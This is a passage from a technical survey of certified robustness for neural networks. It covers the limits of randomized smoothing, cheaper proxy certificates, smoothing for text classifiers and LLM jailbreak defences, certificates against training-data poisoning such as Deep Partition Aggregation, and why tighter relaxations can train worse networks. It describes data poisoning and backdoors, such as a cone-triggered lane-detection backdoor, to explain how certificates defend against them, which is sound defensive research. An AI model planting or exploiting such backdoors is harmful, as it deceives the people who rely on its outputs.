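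The guarantee is weakest when the threat model limits each number separately, as the ℓ∞ norm does. A change of ε to each of d numbers has a Euclidean length of ε√d, so a Euclidean radius R guarantees only ε = R/√d. For σ = 0.5, a unanimous vote gives the largest radius, 1.9, which becomes about 8.8/255 on CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 numbers, but only 1.3/255 on ImageNet. With p = 0.9, the radius of 0.64 becomes 2.9/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4/255 on ImageNet, which is less than one brightness level.

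Three papers published in 2020 made it unlikely that another kind of noise would suit the p = ∞ norm better, which had still seemed possible in 2019. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) studied noise that guarantees robustness for every base classifier. They proved that for a fixed ε and a fixed lead over the runner-up, the noise's standard deviation must grow at least in proportion to ε√d for 99% of the pixels. As images get larger, the noise eventually hides their content.

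Certifying ε = 8/255 on ImageNet through the Euclidean radius requires R = 12.2. With Gaussian noise and 100,000 noisy copies, σ must then be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. Cohen and colleagues observe that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of 4 × 4 pixels, for example, reduces the noise's standard deviation to a quarter. But averaging also removes fine detail, and their best results on ImageNet used σ between 0.25 and 1.

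*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proved a similar limit for any method that uses only the probability of a correct answer under noise. No such method can certify a useful share of inputs at a p = ∞ radius beyond some constant divided by √d. Gaussian noise achieves this rate, up to a constant. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) also found that other noise distributions do essentially no better as d grows.

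The limits apply only to certificates based on the vote share alone, so Yang and colleagues suggest collecting more information about the base classifier. For example, suppose the input is a single number, σ = 0.5, and F returns A within 0.82 of x and B everywhere else. A's share is 0.9, so the formula certifies a radius of 0.64, because a classifier with a single boundary at 0.64 would have the same share. If the vote is repeated with σ = 1, the single-boundary classifier would give A 74% of the vote, but F gives it only 59%. The second vote therefore rules out the single-boundary classifier, the worst case that limited the certificate to 0.64. The true radius of G at σ = 0.5 is about 0.82.

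The review *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) names double-sampling randomized smoothing as one possible solution of this kind, but notes that few researchers have worked on overcoming the limit rather than analysing it. Collecting more votes requires more queries, but the method remains independent of the weights. A bound on the base classifier's Lipschitz constant would also rule out some bad cases, but the certifier would need the weights to compute it.

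### A guarantee on average

The number of noisy copies is a practical obstacle even where the radius is large enough. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) reduced that number for a related task, returning a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, even under attack. It needed about 150 copies per input, compared with around 10,000 for earlier methods. Their 2026 paper with Akhondzadeh applies similar statistics to certificates. It replaces the certificate with a proxy, a test that takes much less computation, and limits how often the proxy makes a mistake.

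The proxy takes one noisy copy of the input and approves the prediction if the classifier's score for the predicted class exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, Zargarbashi and colleagues collect a few hundred unlabelled inputs of the kind they expect in use and run the full smoothing certificate on each. No attack within the radius can change the prediction for an input that passes, so only the inputs that fail can lead to a false approval, where the proxy approves a prediction the attacker has changed. The threshold has to be high enough that the proxy seldom approves those inputs.

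The attacker can also try to raise the proxy's chance of approving. The half-space argument limits this too, because approval is just another yes-or-no function of a noisy input. To keep false approvals below 5% under attacks of size r, the approval rate in the calibration sample has to be below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ).

With σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% at r = 0.14, 0.4% at r = 0.5 and 0.08% at r = 0.75. The rule adds one imaginary false approval to the count as a safety margin, so with 500 calibration inputs the rate can't be lower than 1/501, or about 0.2%. That is above 0.08%, so no useful threshold exists at r = 0.75.

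The table compares the proxy with full smoothing on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images. The "approved" columns include wrong predictions.

| Radius | Smoothing, approved | Smoothing, approved and correct | Proxy, approved | Proxy, approved and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 48.5% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 53.6% | 46.3% | 41.7% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 47.6% | 29.0% | 28.0% |
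| 0.75 | 45.5% | 41.1% | – | – |

Full smoothing took 2,000 passes through the network per image, while the proxy takes one, plus 50 to find the majority label. A system can run the full certificate when the proxy doesn't approve an image. At r = 0.14 this took 829 passes on average and approved 72.4% of images, slightly more than full smoothing, partly because some of the extra approvals are mistakes. Increasing calibration to 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration input made larger radii possible. With the diffusion pipeline, the proxy then approved 38.9% of images at r = 0.75, compared with 59.8% for full smoothing.

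The saving comes from a weaker guarantee. An ordinary smoothing certificate covers one input and can be wrong only if the sampling is unlucky. The proxy guarantees that, on average over future inputs, attackers change the prediction and still obtain approval at most 5% of the time. The rate can be higher for a particular class or an unlucky calibration sample. The guarantee also assumes that the clean inputs resemble the calibration sample. An attacker who chooses which photographs to submit, as well as how to alter them, can look for ones on which the proxy fails.

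Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the full certificate. The saving may well be worth it there, but a decision about a single patient needs a guarantee for that patient's scan.

### Language models

Gaussian noise cannot be applied directly to text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that language models work with a fixed vocabulary of tokens (words or parts of words), so adding a small random number to a token does not produce another token. Smoothing for text therefore needs another kind of randomness, such as hiding or deleting words.

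Hiding words leads to a simple certificate. Suppose a text has 50 words and each vote shows the classifier a random 10 of them, with the other 40 blanked out. If an attacker replaces one word, 80% of the votes don't show it and can't change, so a class with 90% of the vote keeps at least 70%. With two replaced words, 64% of the votes are unaffected and the class keeps at least 54%, so it still wins. With three, its share could fall to 40%, so the certificate fails. Certificates against tampered training data use a similar count, with votes from models trained on different subsets of the data.

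This argument also holds for any classifier, but it too is useful only if the classifier does well under the noise, which here means it can judge a text from a fifth of its words. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested their proxy on a model that sorts news articles into four topics, after fine-tuning it on the matching kind of noise. Their full certificate, which allows for inserted tokens, covered 84.7% of articles with a correct label when the attacker could insert one token, 60.3% for three and 14.5% for five. The proxy covered 66.3%, 23.5% and 4.5%.

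A chatbot's answers are harder to count than topic labels because two long answers are rarely identical. Smoothing a chatbot therefore requires someone to sort its answers into a few classes, such as harmful and harmless, and the certificate depends on that sorting. The attacks also differ, because a person who writes the whole prompt can do far more than insert five tokens into someone else's text.

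The amount of computation is another difficulty, since each vote requires a full run of a large model. *CluCERT* (2025) describes the use of smoothing for text as limited and earlier methods as inefficient. It proposes filtering the input first, so the certified radius applies to the filtered text. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) studies models that take an image and a question and write an answer. Smoothing normally needs tens or hundreds of thousands of samples, which the paper calls impractical for such models, and it works out how the radius and accuracy fall with fewer samples. Its certificates cover only changes to the image, so they don't apply if an attacker rewords the question.

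## The case for certifying the training procedure

An attacker who cannot alter a deployed model's inputs may still be able to alter its training data. Developers often collect this data from the web or from users, in amounts too large to check by hand. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier demonstration that $60 would have been enough to poison several widely used web-scale datasets.

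None of the certificates described so far covers such an attack, because each one applies only to a finished model. Suppose the attacker's examples cause a network to classify one particular stop sign as a speed limit sign. The network may well be locally robust at a photograph of that sign, in which case the certificate correctly guarantees that small changes to the photograph won't change the wrong answer.

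Backdoors are harder to notice because the model behaves normally until it sees a trigger that the attacker planted through the training data. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, give the example of a lane-detection system that misreads the markings when a traffic cone is in view. A cone changes a photograph by far more than 2/255 per number, so a model with this backdoor can still be certified at that radius on every ordinary photograph of the road. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) found that poisoned training data can also shrink the radii that randomized smoothing later certifies.

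### Every dataset within a budget

Let D be the training set, M the training procedure and M(D) the model it produces. A poisoning certificate at an input x, with a budget of k changes, is a proof that

M(D′)(x) = M(D)(x) for every D′ that differs from D in at most k examples.

A local robustness certificate covers every input within ε of x for one set of weights. A poisoning certificate covers every training dataset within the poisoning budget, so the weights can vary while the input stays the same. Neither guarantee implies the other. A model that would give the same answer at x after any small change to its training data can still change its answer when x changes slightly, and a model that is robust at x might have learned its answer from a single poisoned example.

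Deleting nine of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images can produce about 5 × 10³⁶ different datasets, and insertions would add more. Testing each one takes a full training run instead of one pass through a network.

The developer doesn't need a clean copy of the data. If the dataset is already poisoned but differs from the clean one in at most k examples, the clean dataset is one of the D′ in the statement, so the prediction is the same as if the model had been trained on it. That prediction may still be wrong, since models trained on clean data also make mistakes.

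### Deep Partition Aggregation

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA; Levine and Feizi, 2020) proves this statement without analysing how a network learns. DPA first uses a hash function to assign each training example to one of k parts. For images, the hash is the remainder when the sum of the pixel values is divided by k. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so inserting or deleting one example leaves all the others in the same parts.

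The developer then trains one model on each part. Training has to be deterministic, meaning that the same part always produces the same model, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seed. To classify a new input, the models vote, and ties go to the class with the lower number.

One inserted or deleted example changes one part, so it changes at most one model and one vote. In the worst case that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If n₁ models vote for the winner and n₂ for the runner-up, the number of changes the prediction can withstand is

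(n₁ − n₂)/2, rounded down, if the winner would also win a tie, and

(n₁ − n₂ − 1)/2, rounded down, if it would lose one.

Suppose 50 models vote, with 32 for "dog", 10 for "cat" and the rest spread across other labels. With 11 insertions or deletions, the attacker can force a tie at 21 votes each. If ties go to "dog", the prediction withstands all 11. If they go to "cat", it withstands only 10, which leave "dog" ahead by at least 22 votes to 20. Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may land in a different part. A guarantee against 11 insertions or deletions therefore covers five altered examples.

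The same count covers backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), provided the trigger would not work without poisoned training data. The paper also describes bagging, a related method that trains models on random, possibly overlapping subsets and gives only probabilistic guarantees.

DPA works with any type of model, but it depends on how the models are trained. The proof assumes nothing about them except that training is deterministic, so they can be neural networks of any design. Randomized smoothing is similarly general, but it can be applied to a finished classifier. To use DPA, a developer who has already trained one network on all the data has to start again and train k networks.

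The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The median budget is the largest number of changes at which at least half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified. In the "labels only" rows, the attacker can change labels but not images, and the budget counts changed labels.

| Dataset and attack | Models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median budget |
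|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, insertions and deletions | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, insertions and deletions | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |
| CIFAR-10, labels only | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
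| CIFAR-10, labels only | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

With k models, the budget cannot exceed k/2, so a large budget requires many models, each trained on few examples. This matters little on MNIST, where the majority vote is usually correct even when the individual models are weak. On CIFAR-10, splitting the data into 1,000 parts leaves each model about 50 photographs for ten classes, and the majority vote is correct less than half the time.

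Results are much better when the attacker can change only labels, because the images are then trustworthy. One network can learn features from all the images without their labels, and every model in the vote can use those features.

The trade-off may be hard to avoid. If a model needs n examples to be accurate, N examples are enough for only N/n models, which limits the budget to N/(2n). *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on the robustness of any defence. If the conjecture is true, DPA comes within a constant factor of that limit when it uses the learner that needs the least data, so better learners would help more than better ways of voting.

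### Bounds on where gradient descent can end

Other researchers keep the single network and the usual training algorithm, and analyze that algorithm as part of the proof. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) computes an interval for each weight that contains every value the weight could reach under the attack.

Each weight's interval starts as a single point, the initial weight. At each training step, the method bounds the gradient of every example in the batch over all the weights in the current intervals. It then assumes the attacker has altered the n examples that would do the most damage. It multiplies the resulting range of gradients by the learning rate and subtracts it from the current intervals to get the next ones. After training, the method passes an input through the network using the final intervals as weights.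 If the predicted class has the highest score for all weights in those intervals, no attack within the budget could have changed the prediction.

To illustrate, suppose a model has a single weight θ that starts at 0. The loss on an example with label y is (θ − y)²/2, so the gradient is θ − y. Every batch contains the same four examples, all with label 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. The attacker can change one label to any value between 0 and 1.

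Without an attack, the first step takes θ to 0.5. If one label becomes 0, the average gradient is −0.75 instead of −1, and θ reaches only 0.375. The interval after one step is [0.375, 0.5], which is exact. After the second step, the method gives [0.5, 0.8125], although the attacker can only reach values from 0.5625 to 0.75. The upper limit is too high because it combines the largest weight, 0.5, with the gradient at the smallest, 0.375. If the model predicts class A whenever θ is above 0.4, the certificate still holds with this wider interval.

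In a real network this looseness builds up with every step, layer and weight. The method also picks the n most damaging examples separately for each weight, which no actual attack could do. Sosnin and colleagues therefore often need larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. Their bounds are weakest for problems with many classes.

The method did not outperform DPA in any reported setting. On MNIST with altered labels, it beat an earlier smoothing-based certificate for linear models only when few labels were altered. Its advantage is that it needs one network instead of the 3,000 in the DPA ensemble it was compared with, and it typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

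The results are more useful for fine-tuning, where a developer adjusts part of a trained network on new data. In one experiment, Sosnin and colleagues trained a network to separate normal from abnormal retinal scans, leaving out drusen, the rarest abnormality. They then fine-tuned its last layers on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed drusen. Fine-tuning was guaranteed to improve accuracy as long as fewer than about 600 drusen scans per batch could have wrong labels. They also bounded the error of a network that predicts steering angles, after fine-tuning it on a video with difficult lighting.

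These budgets are not comparable with DPA's. The limit n applies to each batch, while DPA's applies to the whole training set. In many of the experiments, the attacker is also limited to small changes to each example. To cover arbitrary insertions, the developer does have to change the training algorithm, by clipping the gradients to limit how far any one example can move the weights.

The 2025 paper by Sosnin and colleagues extends the method to deleted training data, which matters when people ask a company to remove their records from a model. It also replaces the intervals with shapes that record how weights depend on each other. The shapes give tighter bounds, but the most precise version requires solving an NP-hard problem.

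### Exact answers for very wide networks

A third approach avoids following the training steps by studying networks so wide that their training has a simple mathematical description. In the limit of infinite width, training a network with a particular loss (the soft-margin loss) gives the same predictions as a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. The machine compares examples using the neural tangent kernel,

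Q(i, j) = the expected dot product of the gradients of the network's output at examples i and j,

where the gradients are with respect to the weights, and the average is over random starting weights. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, the prediction for a test input t is the sign of

the sum over training examples i of αᵢ × yᵢ × Q(t, i).

Here yᵢ is the label of example i, and αᵢ is a weight between 0 and a constant C that training determines.

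An attacker who flips labels changes the yᵢ directly and the αᵢ through training, so finding the worst flips is an optimisation problem with training as a second optimisation problem inside it. Sabanayagam and colleagues replace the inner problem with equations that hold if and only if training has finished, and turn the full problem into a mixed-integer linear program. The solution is exact, so if it is positive, no permitted set of flips changes the prediction, and otherwise some set does.

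The certificate was tested on graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them. One dataset, drawn from Cora-ML, contains machine-learning papers from two subject classes, linked by citations. Twenty of the papers were labelled for training. With one flipped label, a graph network called APPNP had a certified accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 22.7% for a plain network that ignores the citations. With four flips, no network had any certified predictions.

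That result assumes the attacker can choose different flips for each test paper. In practice the developer trains once, so the attacker must use the same flips for all of them. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore also count how many predictions survive the single most damaging set of flips. With four flips, over 40% survived for each of the graph networks they plotted. DPA's published budgets use the first, more pessimistic count.

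*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kernel to certify predictions against an attacker who slightly changes the training inputs but not the labels. It also covers backdoors, where the attacker changes the test input as well. The certificate is sound but not exact, because it replaces the kernel values an attacker can reach with a range for each entry. It still certified some predictions when the attacker could slightly alter every labelled example. A certificate that allows arbitrary changes to the affected examples, as DPA's does, can't certify anything in that case.

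The exact method is practical only with a few hundred labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit by making C very small. It proves that every αᵢ then equals C whatever the labels are, so the prediction is the sign of the sum of yᵢ × Q(t, i). Flipping a label reverses the sign of its term, so the attacker's best plan is to start with the labels whose terms most support the prediction. If the terms are 4, 3, 3, 2 and −1, the sum is 11. The first flip lowers it to 3 and the second to −3, so the prediction withstands exactly one flip.

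This calculation is fast enough for CIFAR-10. A single model could certify some test images against 1,000 flipped labels, 2% of the training set, while a DPA vote among 1,000 models can never certify against more than 500. However, the CIFAR-10 model has no non-linear units, so it is effectively a linear classifier on features that another network learned from the unlabelled images.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also use these counts to improve DPA, which assumes that one flipped label is enough to change a model's vote. Suppose three of five models vote for A and two for B. DPA can't certify the prediction against even one flipped label, because one changed vote would give B the majority. But if each of the three models voting for A needs at least eight flipped labels to change its vote, the prediction withstands any seven flips.

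With one type of wide network on CIFAR-10, this method gave a median budget of 219 flips with 10 models and 173 with 1,000. Mohgaonkar and colleagues conclude that strong certificates don't always need a large ensemble. The result also shows that splitting the data can waste some of the robustness a model already has. It is not a record, because Levine and Feizi had reported 392 flips with 1,000 models of another type, on a stricter measure that also counts misclassified images.

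The difference between a network of finite width w and the support vector machine is at most proportional to ln w/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. The certificates are therefore exact only in the limit of infinite width and don't automatically apply to a network of ordinary size. Research on other attacks continues, for example in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026).

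### The price of covering the training run

The most obvious objection, at least to DPA, is the computation it requires. Training is fairly quick. Levine and Feizi needed about a minute and a half for each of the 50 CIFAR-10 models, or 75 minutes in total on one GPU. The larger burden comes after training, because the developer has to store all the models and run every one for each prediction.

The loss of accuracy is harder to accept. The DPA vote classified 70.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 85.0% for LipNeXt, which also gives up some accuracy for certificates. In return, DPA's predictions for half of the test images withstand nine insertions or deletions, which is less than 0.02% of the training set. Sosnin and colleagues cite attacks that poison 1% of the data, which would be 500 images. Certificates against flipped labels allow many more changes, but they hold only if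 nobody has tampered with the images. That may be a reasonable assumption when a hospital owns its scans and pays outsiders to label them, but it isn't for images from the open web.

Someone also has to choose the budget. An engineer can look at a photograph and judge whether a change of 2/255 is visible, but usually can't know how many of a million web pages an attacker controls.

A poisoning certificate is only as reliable as the account of the training run. A customer who receives 50 models can count their votes, but can't tell from the weights whether the developer trained each one on a separate part of the data. If every model had used all the data, one poisoned example could change all 50 votes, and the calculated budget would be wrong. The methods that follow gradient descent need more information about the run. The 2025 version assumes that the order of the data, the starting weights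 and settings such as the learning rate stay the same whatever the attacker does. Developers often choose such settings based on results on the data, which gives a poisoner some influence over them.

Regulators may accept evidence about training that falls short of a proof. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) names "learning assurance" among the foundations of safe and trustworthy AI in aviation in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning. Good records of data and training can make tampering less likely and easier to trace, but they don't limit what an undetected poisoned example could do to the model.

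An auditor who doesn't trust the developer's account can repeat the training run, given the original data, code and random seeds. This is feasible for 50 small image classifiers, but not for a large model whose developer won't release the training data.

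## Does a failed certificate show a fragile model or an unsuitable verifier?

When a verifier can't certify an input, the network may be fragile around that input, or the verifier's bounds may be too loose. Mangal and colleagues treat low certified accuracy as a reason to train a different network, while Dathathri and colleagues treat it as a reason to build a better verifier. Changing the verifier while keeping the weights fixed is one way to separate the two explanations.

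### The same weights under different verifiers

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained each MNIST network with one relaxation and then certified it with several others. DeepZ gives the same bounds as Wong and Kolter's method, while CROWN draws a line of slope 0 or 1 below each unstable ReLU. On ordinary networks, DeepZ and CROWN both certify far more images than interval bounds do.

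The DeepZ and CROWN headings seem to be swapped in the published table, because its figures match the paper's main results only when the headings are switched. The table below uses the corrected headings. Its last three columns give certified accuracy.

| Network and radius | Trained with | Accuracy under PGD attack | Intervals | DeepZ | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, ε = 0.1 | Intervals | 90.7% | 89.5% | 44.7% | 67.0% |
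| Fully connected, ε = 0.3 | Intervals | 80.8% | 74.0% | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Convolutional, ε = 0.1 | Intervals | 95.0% | 94.6% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| Convolutional, ε = 0.3 | Intervals | 89.7% | 86.8% | 12.4% | 46.7% |
| Fully connected, ε = 0.1 | DeepZ | 95.1% | 0% | 92.5% | 93.0% |
| Fully connected, ε = 0.3 | DeepZ | 77.9% | 0% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Convolutional, ε = 0.1 | DeepZ | 95.7% | 12.0% | 94.9% | 95.1% |
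| Convolutional, ε = 0.3 | DeepZ | 87.0% | 0.4% | 69.8% | 74.0% |

In the fourth row, intervals prove that at least 86.8% of the images are both robust and correctly classified. DeepZ certifies 12.4% of them, so nearly all its failures there are due to the verifier, not the model. Jovanović and colleagues write that almost all the interval-trained networks do extremely badly under DeepZ. With the headings corrected, this is true of the two networks at ε = 0.3 but not of the convolutional network at ε = 0.1, where DeepZ loses only two points. Intervals do badly more consistently on the four DeepZ-trained networks, certifying almost nothing on three and only 12% on the other.

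Intervals can give tighter bounds than DeepZ, despite DeepZ's reputation for being tighter. Take the network ReLU(x) + 0.3 for x in [−1, 1]. A ReLU is never negative, so intervals give a lower bound of 0.3, which is exact. DeepZ's lower line for the ReLU has slope ½ and falls to −0.5 at x = −1, so its bound for the network is −0.2 and it gives no certificate. On the three-ReLU network g from the earlier example, DeepZ is tighter, with a lower bound of −0.2 compared with −1.7 for intervals. DeepZ is tighter on most ordinary networks, but often not on networks produced by interval training.

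Among the relaxations in the study, only hBox is provably at least as tight as intervals on every network. It uses interval bounds for unstable ReLUs and treats everything else exactly. On the DeepZ-trained convolutional network at ε = 0.1, replacing intervals with hBox raises certified accuracy from 12.0% to 92.6%.

Li and colleagues found similar mismatches on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They trained seven network designs, once against PGD attacks and once with CROWN-IBP, and gave each verifier 60 seconds per image on the same 100 test images. Intervals certified no images on the adversarially trained networks, but between 25% and 38% on those trained with CROWN-IBP. On the largest network trained with CROWN-IBP, which has about 200,000 neurons, intervals certified 28% of images, Wong and Kolter's method 5%, and CROWN none. A verifier could score zero in these tests because its bounds were too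 loose or because it was too slow.

The mismatch also occurs with randomized smoothing. Li and colleagues explain that a network trained on noisy images may have many unstable ReLUs, which loosen the linear bounds, and that a network trained for linear bounds was not trained on noisy images.

Adversarially trained networks have no matching verifier. Jovanović and colleagues trained the convolutional MNIST network against PGD attacks at ε = 0.3, and it classified 91.0% of images correctly under attack, slightly more than the interval-trained version. The best of their five relaxations certified 11.9%. We can't tell from these two figures whether the network is nearly as robust as the attack result suggests or much less robust.

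### Why tighter relaxations can train worse networks

Even if each network suits the relaxation that trained it, the tightest relaxation is often not the best one to train with in practice. Jovanović and colleagues call this the paradox of certified training. They measured tightness on an ordinary MNIST network as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. They then trained new networks with each relaxation and certified each network with the relaxation that trained it, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. CROWN-IBP here means the version without the later shift to plain intervals.

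| Relaxation | Tightness | Loss has jumps | High sensitivity | Certified, MNIST | Certified, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | No | No | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | Yes | No | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | Yes | Yes | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | No | Yes | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | Yes | Yes | 70.2% | Out of memory |

The paradox rarely appears at small radii. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, DeepZ training slightly beat interval training on both designs. Even at ε = 0.3, the networks differ less in robustness than in how easy they are to certify. The convolutional networks trained with intervals and with DeepZ differ by 17 points in certified accuracy but by less than three points in accuracy under attack.

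A looser bound can't be better in principle. For any given weights, hBox certifies every image that intervals certify, so the highest certified accuracy it can reach is at least as high as with intervals. Since hBox training nevertheless gave worse results, gradient descent must have failed to find good weights. Jovanović and colleagues trace this failure to two properties of the loss, which they call continuity and sensitivity.

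Their example of a discontinuity needs only one neuron. Let

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, for x in [−1, 1],

where training can change only w. For any w up to 1 the true minimum of y is 1, and the interval bound is also 1. CROWN chooses slope 0 for its lower line if w ≤ 0 and slope 1 if w > 0. Its lower bound is therefore 1 up to w = 0, drops to almost 0 just above that, and then climbs back as w for w between 0 and 1. Starting from w = 0.1, gradient ascent on the bound increases w, although a much better bound lies a short distance the other way. A large network has a possible jump of this kind at every neuron.

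DeepZ has no jumps, because its slope changes gradually, but its bound for the same neuron is (1 + w²)/2. The true minimum is flat, while the bound curves and has a low point at w = 0. Deeper networks make the curve more complicated. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by δ in a fixed direction and write the final bound as a ratio of polynomials in δ. The sensitivity is the highest degree these polynomials can have. For intervals and hBox it is 1. For DeepZ and CROWN it can reach

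2 × 3ᴮ × Mᴮ⁺¹,

where M is the number of neurons per layer and B is the number of ReLU layers after the first. With four ReLU layers and 100 neurons per layer, the limit is 5.4 billion. Real networks may stay far below it, but a loss with even a small fraction of that complexity can have many poor local optima.

Comparing relaxations doesn't prove this explanation, because the relaxations differ in several ways at once. Jovanović and colleagues ran a more controlled test that comes closer. They loosened interval training by widening each interval before it reached a ReLU. One version always widened by 2 on each side, and networks trained with it reached 73.4% certified accuracy on MNIST. Other versions were tighter because they widened by an amount that jumped between 0 and 2 as the interval moved. With few jumps, certified accuracy rose to 78.3%. With about 300 times as many jumps, it fell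 to 24.9%, although the bounds were about equally tight. When the intervals were widened by only 0.01, all the versions scored about 86%, so small jumps do little harm.

They also tried to repair the relaxations directly, but removing one fault usually introduced another, and no modified relaxation beat plain intervals. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, instead keep the relaxation and smooth the loss. They replace the loss at the current weights with its average over weights with Gaussian noise added:

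smoothed loss at θ = the average of L(θ + noise).

Despite the name, this is unrelated to randomized smoothing, because the noise exists only during training and the verifier later checks an ordinary network.

In the one-neuron example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 turns CROWN's drop into a slope. The averaged bound is 0.98 at w = −0.2, 0.54 at w = 0 and 0.22 at w = 0.2, so gradient ascent from w = 0.1 now moves back towards the better side. Balauca and colleagues prove that the smoothed loss has no jumps and that smoothing makes local optima shallower. On a small convolutional network, a standard deviation of 0.000001 was too little to remove a poor local minimum, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 was so much that it flattened the whole loss.

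The average can't be computed exactly, so its gradient is estimated from random samples of the weights. The table shows certified accuracy with ordinary gradients and with the faster of the two estimators. The relaxation used is DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN.

| Relaxation | Ordinary gradient | Smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 91.23% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.71% |
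| CROWN (DeepPoly) | 90.04% | 91.88% |

Smoothing helped the two relaxations whose losses have jumps and slightly hurt intervals, whose loss has none. The explanation predicts this pattern, which is better evidence for it than the original ranking. The practical gain is small, since the best result beats plain interval training by only 0.65 points, though Balauca and colleagues report larger advantages for deeper networks.

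### Blaming the function or its weights

A robust network may fail interval verification because no network computing its function could pass, or because its particular weights make the interval bounds too loose. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) rule out the first explanation, up to a small error. They prove that for every continuous function f on a closed, bounded domain and every error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds, on any box of inputs where f has range [l, u], contain [l + δ, u − δ] and lie inside [l − δ, u + δ].

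The proof cuts the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a small network for each slice. Each network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and its interval bounds stay within that range. For a given box, the network for a slice well below all the values of f outputs exactly 1, and the network for a slice well above them outputs exactly 0. Only slices close to the minimum or maximum are uncertain. At most two are uncertain at each end, so the total error at each end is at most δ, however many slices there are.

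To apply this to a classifier, let f give each class its lead over its strongest rival. A prediction is then robust if the predicted class's lead stays above zero throughout the ball. If δ is smaller than the smallest lead within the balls around the robust images in a finite test set, intervals certify all of those images. Baader and colleagues conclude that for any trained network there is another, equally accurate network that intervals can certify as well as a complete verifier certifies the original. If training doesn't find that network, either the chosen architecture was too small or the optimiser failed. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) proves a similar theorem for squashable activation functions, so the result isn't limited to ReLU networks.

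The small error is unavoidable even for |x|, but network size is a more serious limit. The construction places its pieces on a grid fine enough to follow f. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, a grid with only two points per input dimension has 2³⁰⁷² points, a 925-digit number. Smaller networks may exist for the functions that matter in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

There is probably no fast general method for finding such a network either. The 3-SAT networks from the NP-completeness proof can be modified by subtracting a large enough penalty for inputs other than 0 and 1. The largest output is then the maximum number of clauses that can be true together. If someone could quickly convert any network into one with nearly exact interval bounds, a single pass of intervals would give that number to within a fraction of a clause, which is enough to solve 3-SAT. Unless P = NP, the conversion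 must therefore be slow for some networks. Complete verifiers face the same difficulty, but here it arises while choosing the weights.

A fragile function therefore can't get a valid certificate, whatever its weights. When a robust function fails interval verification, there are always other weights for the same function that would pass. But this is little help to a developer who can't find them, and in practice certified training usually changes the function as well.

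### A study in which adversarial training wins

The findings of Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) in *Veriphi* contradict most of the evidence so far. They found that adversarial training gave far more certificates than interval training on CIFAR-10, and they advise practitioners not to prefer certified training in general. They tested 512 images per radius, using bounds from the CROWN family.

| Radius | Ordinary training | Interval training | Adversarial training |
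|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 82% | 78% | 94% |
| 0.002 | 55% | 51% | 90% |
| 0.004 | 13% | 10% | 80% |
| 0.006 | 1% | 1% | 67% |
| 0.008 | 0% | 0% | 58% |

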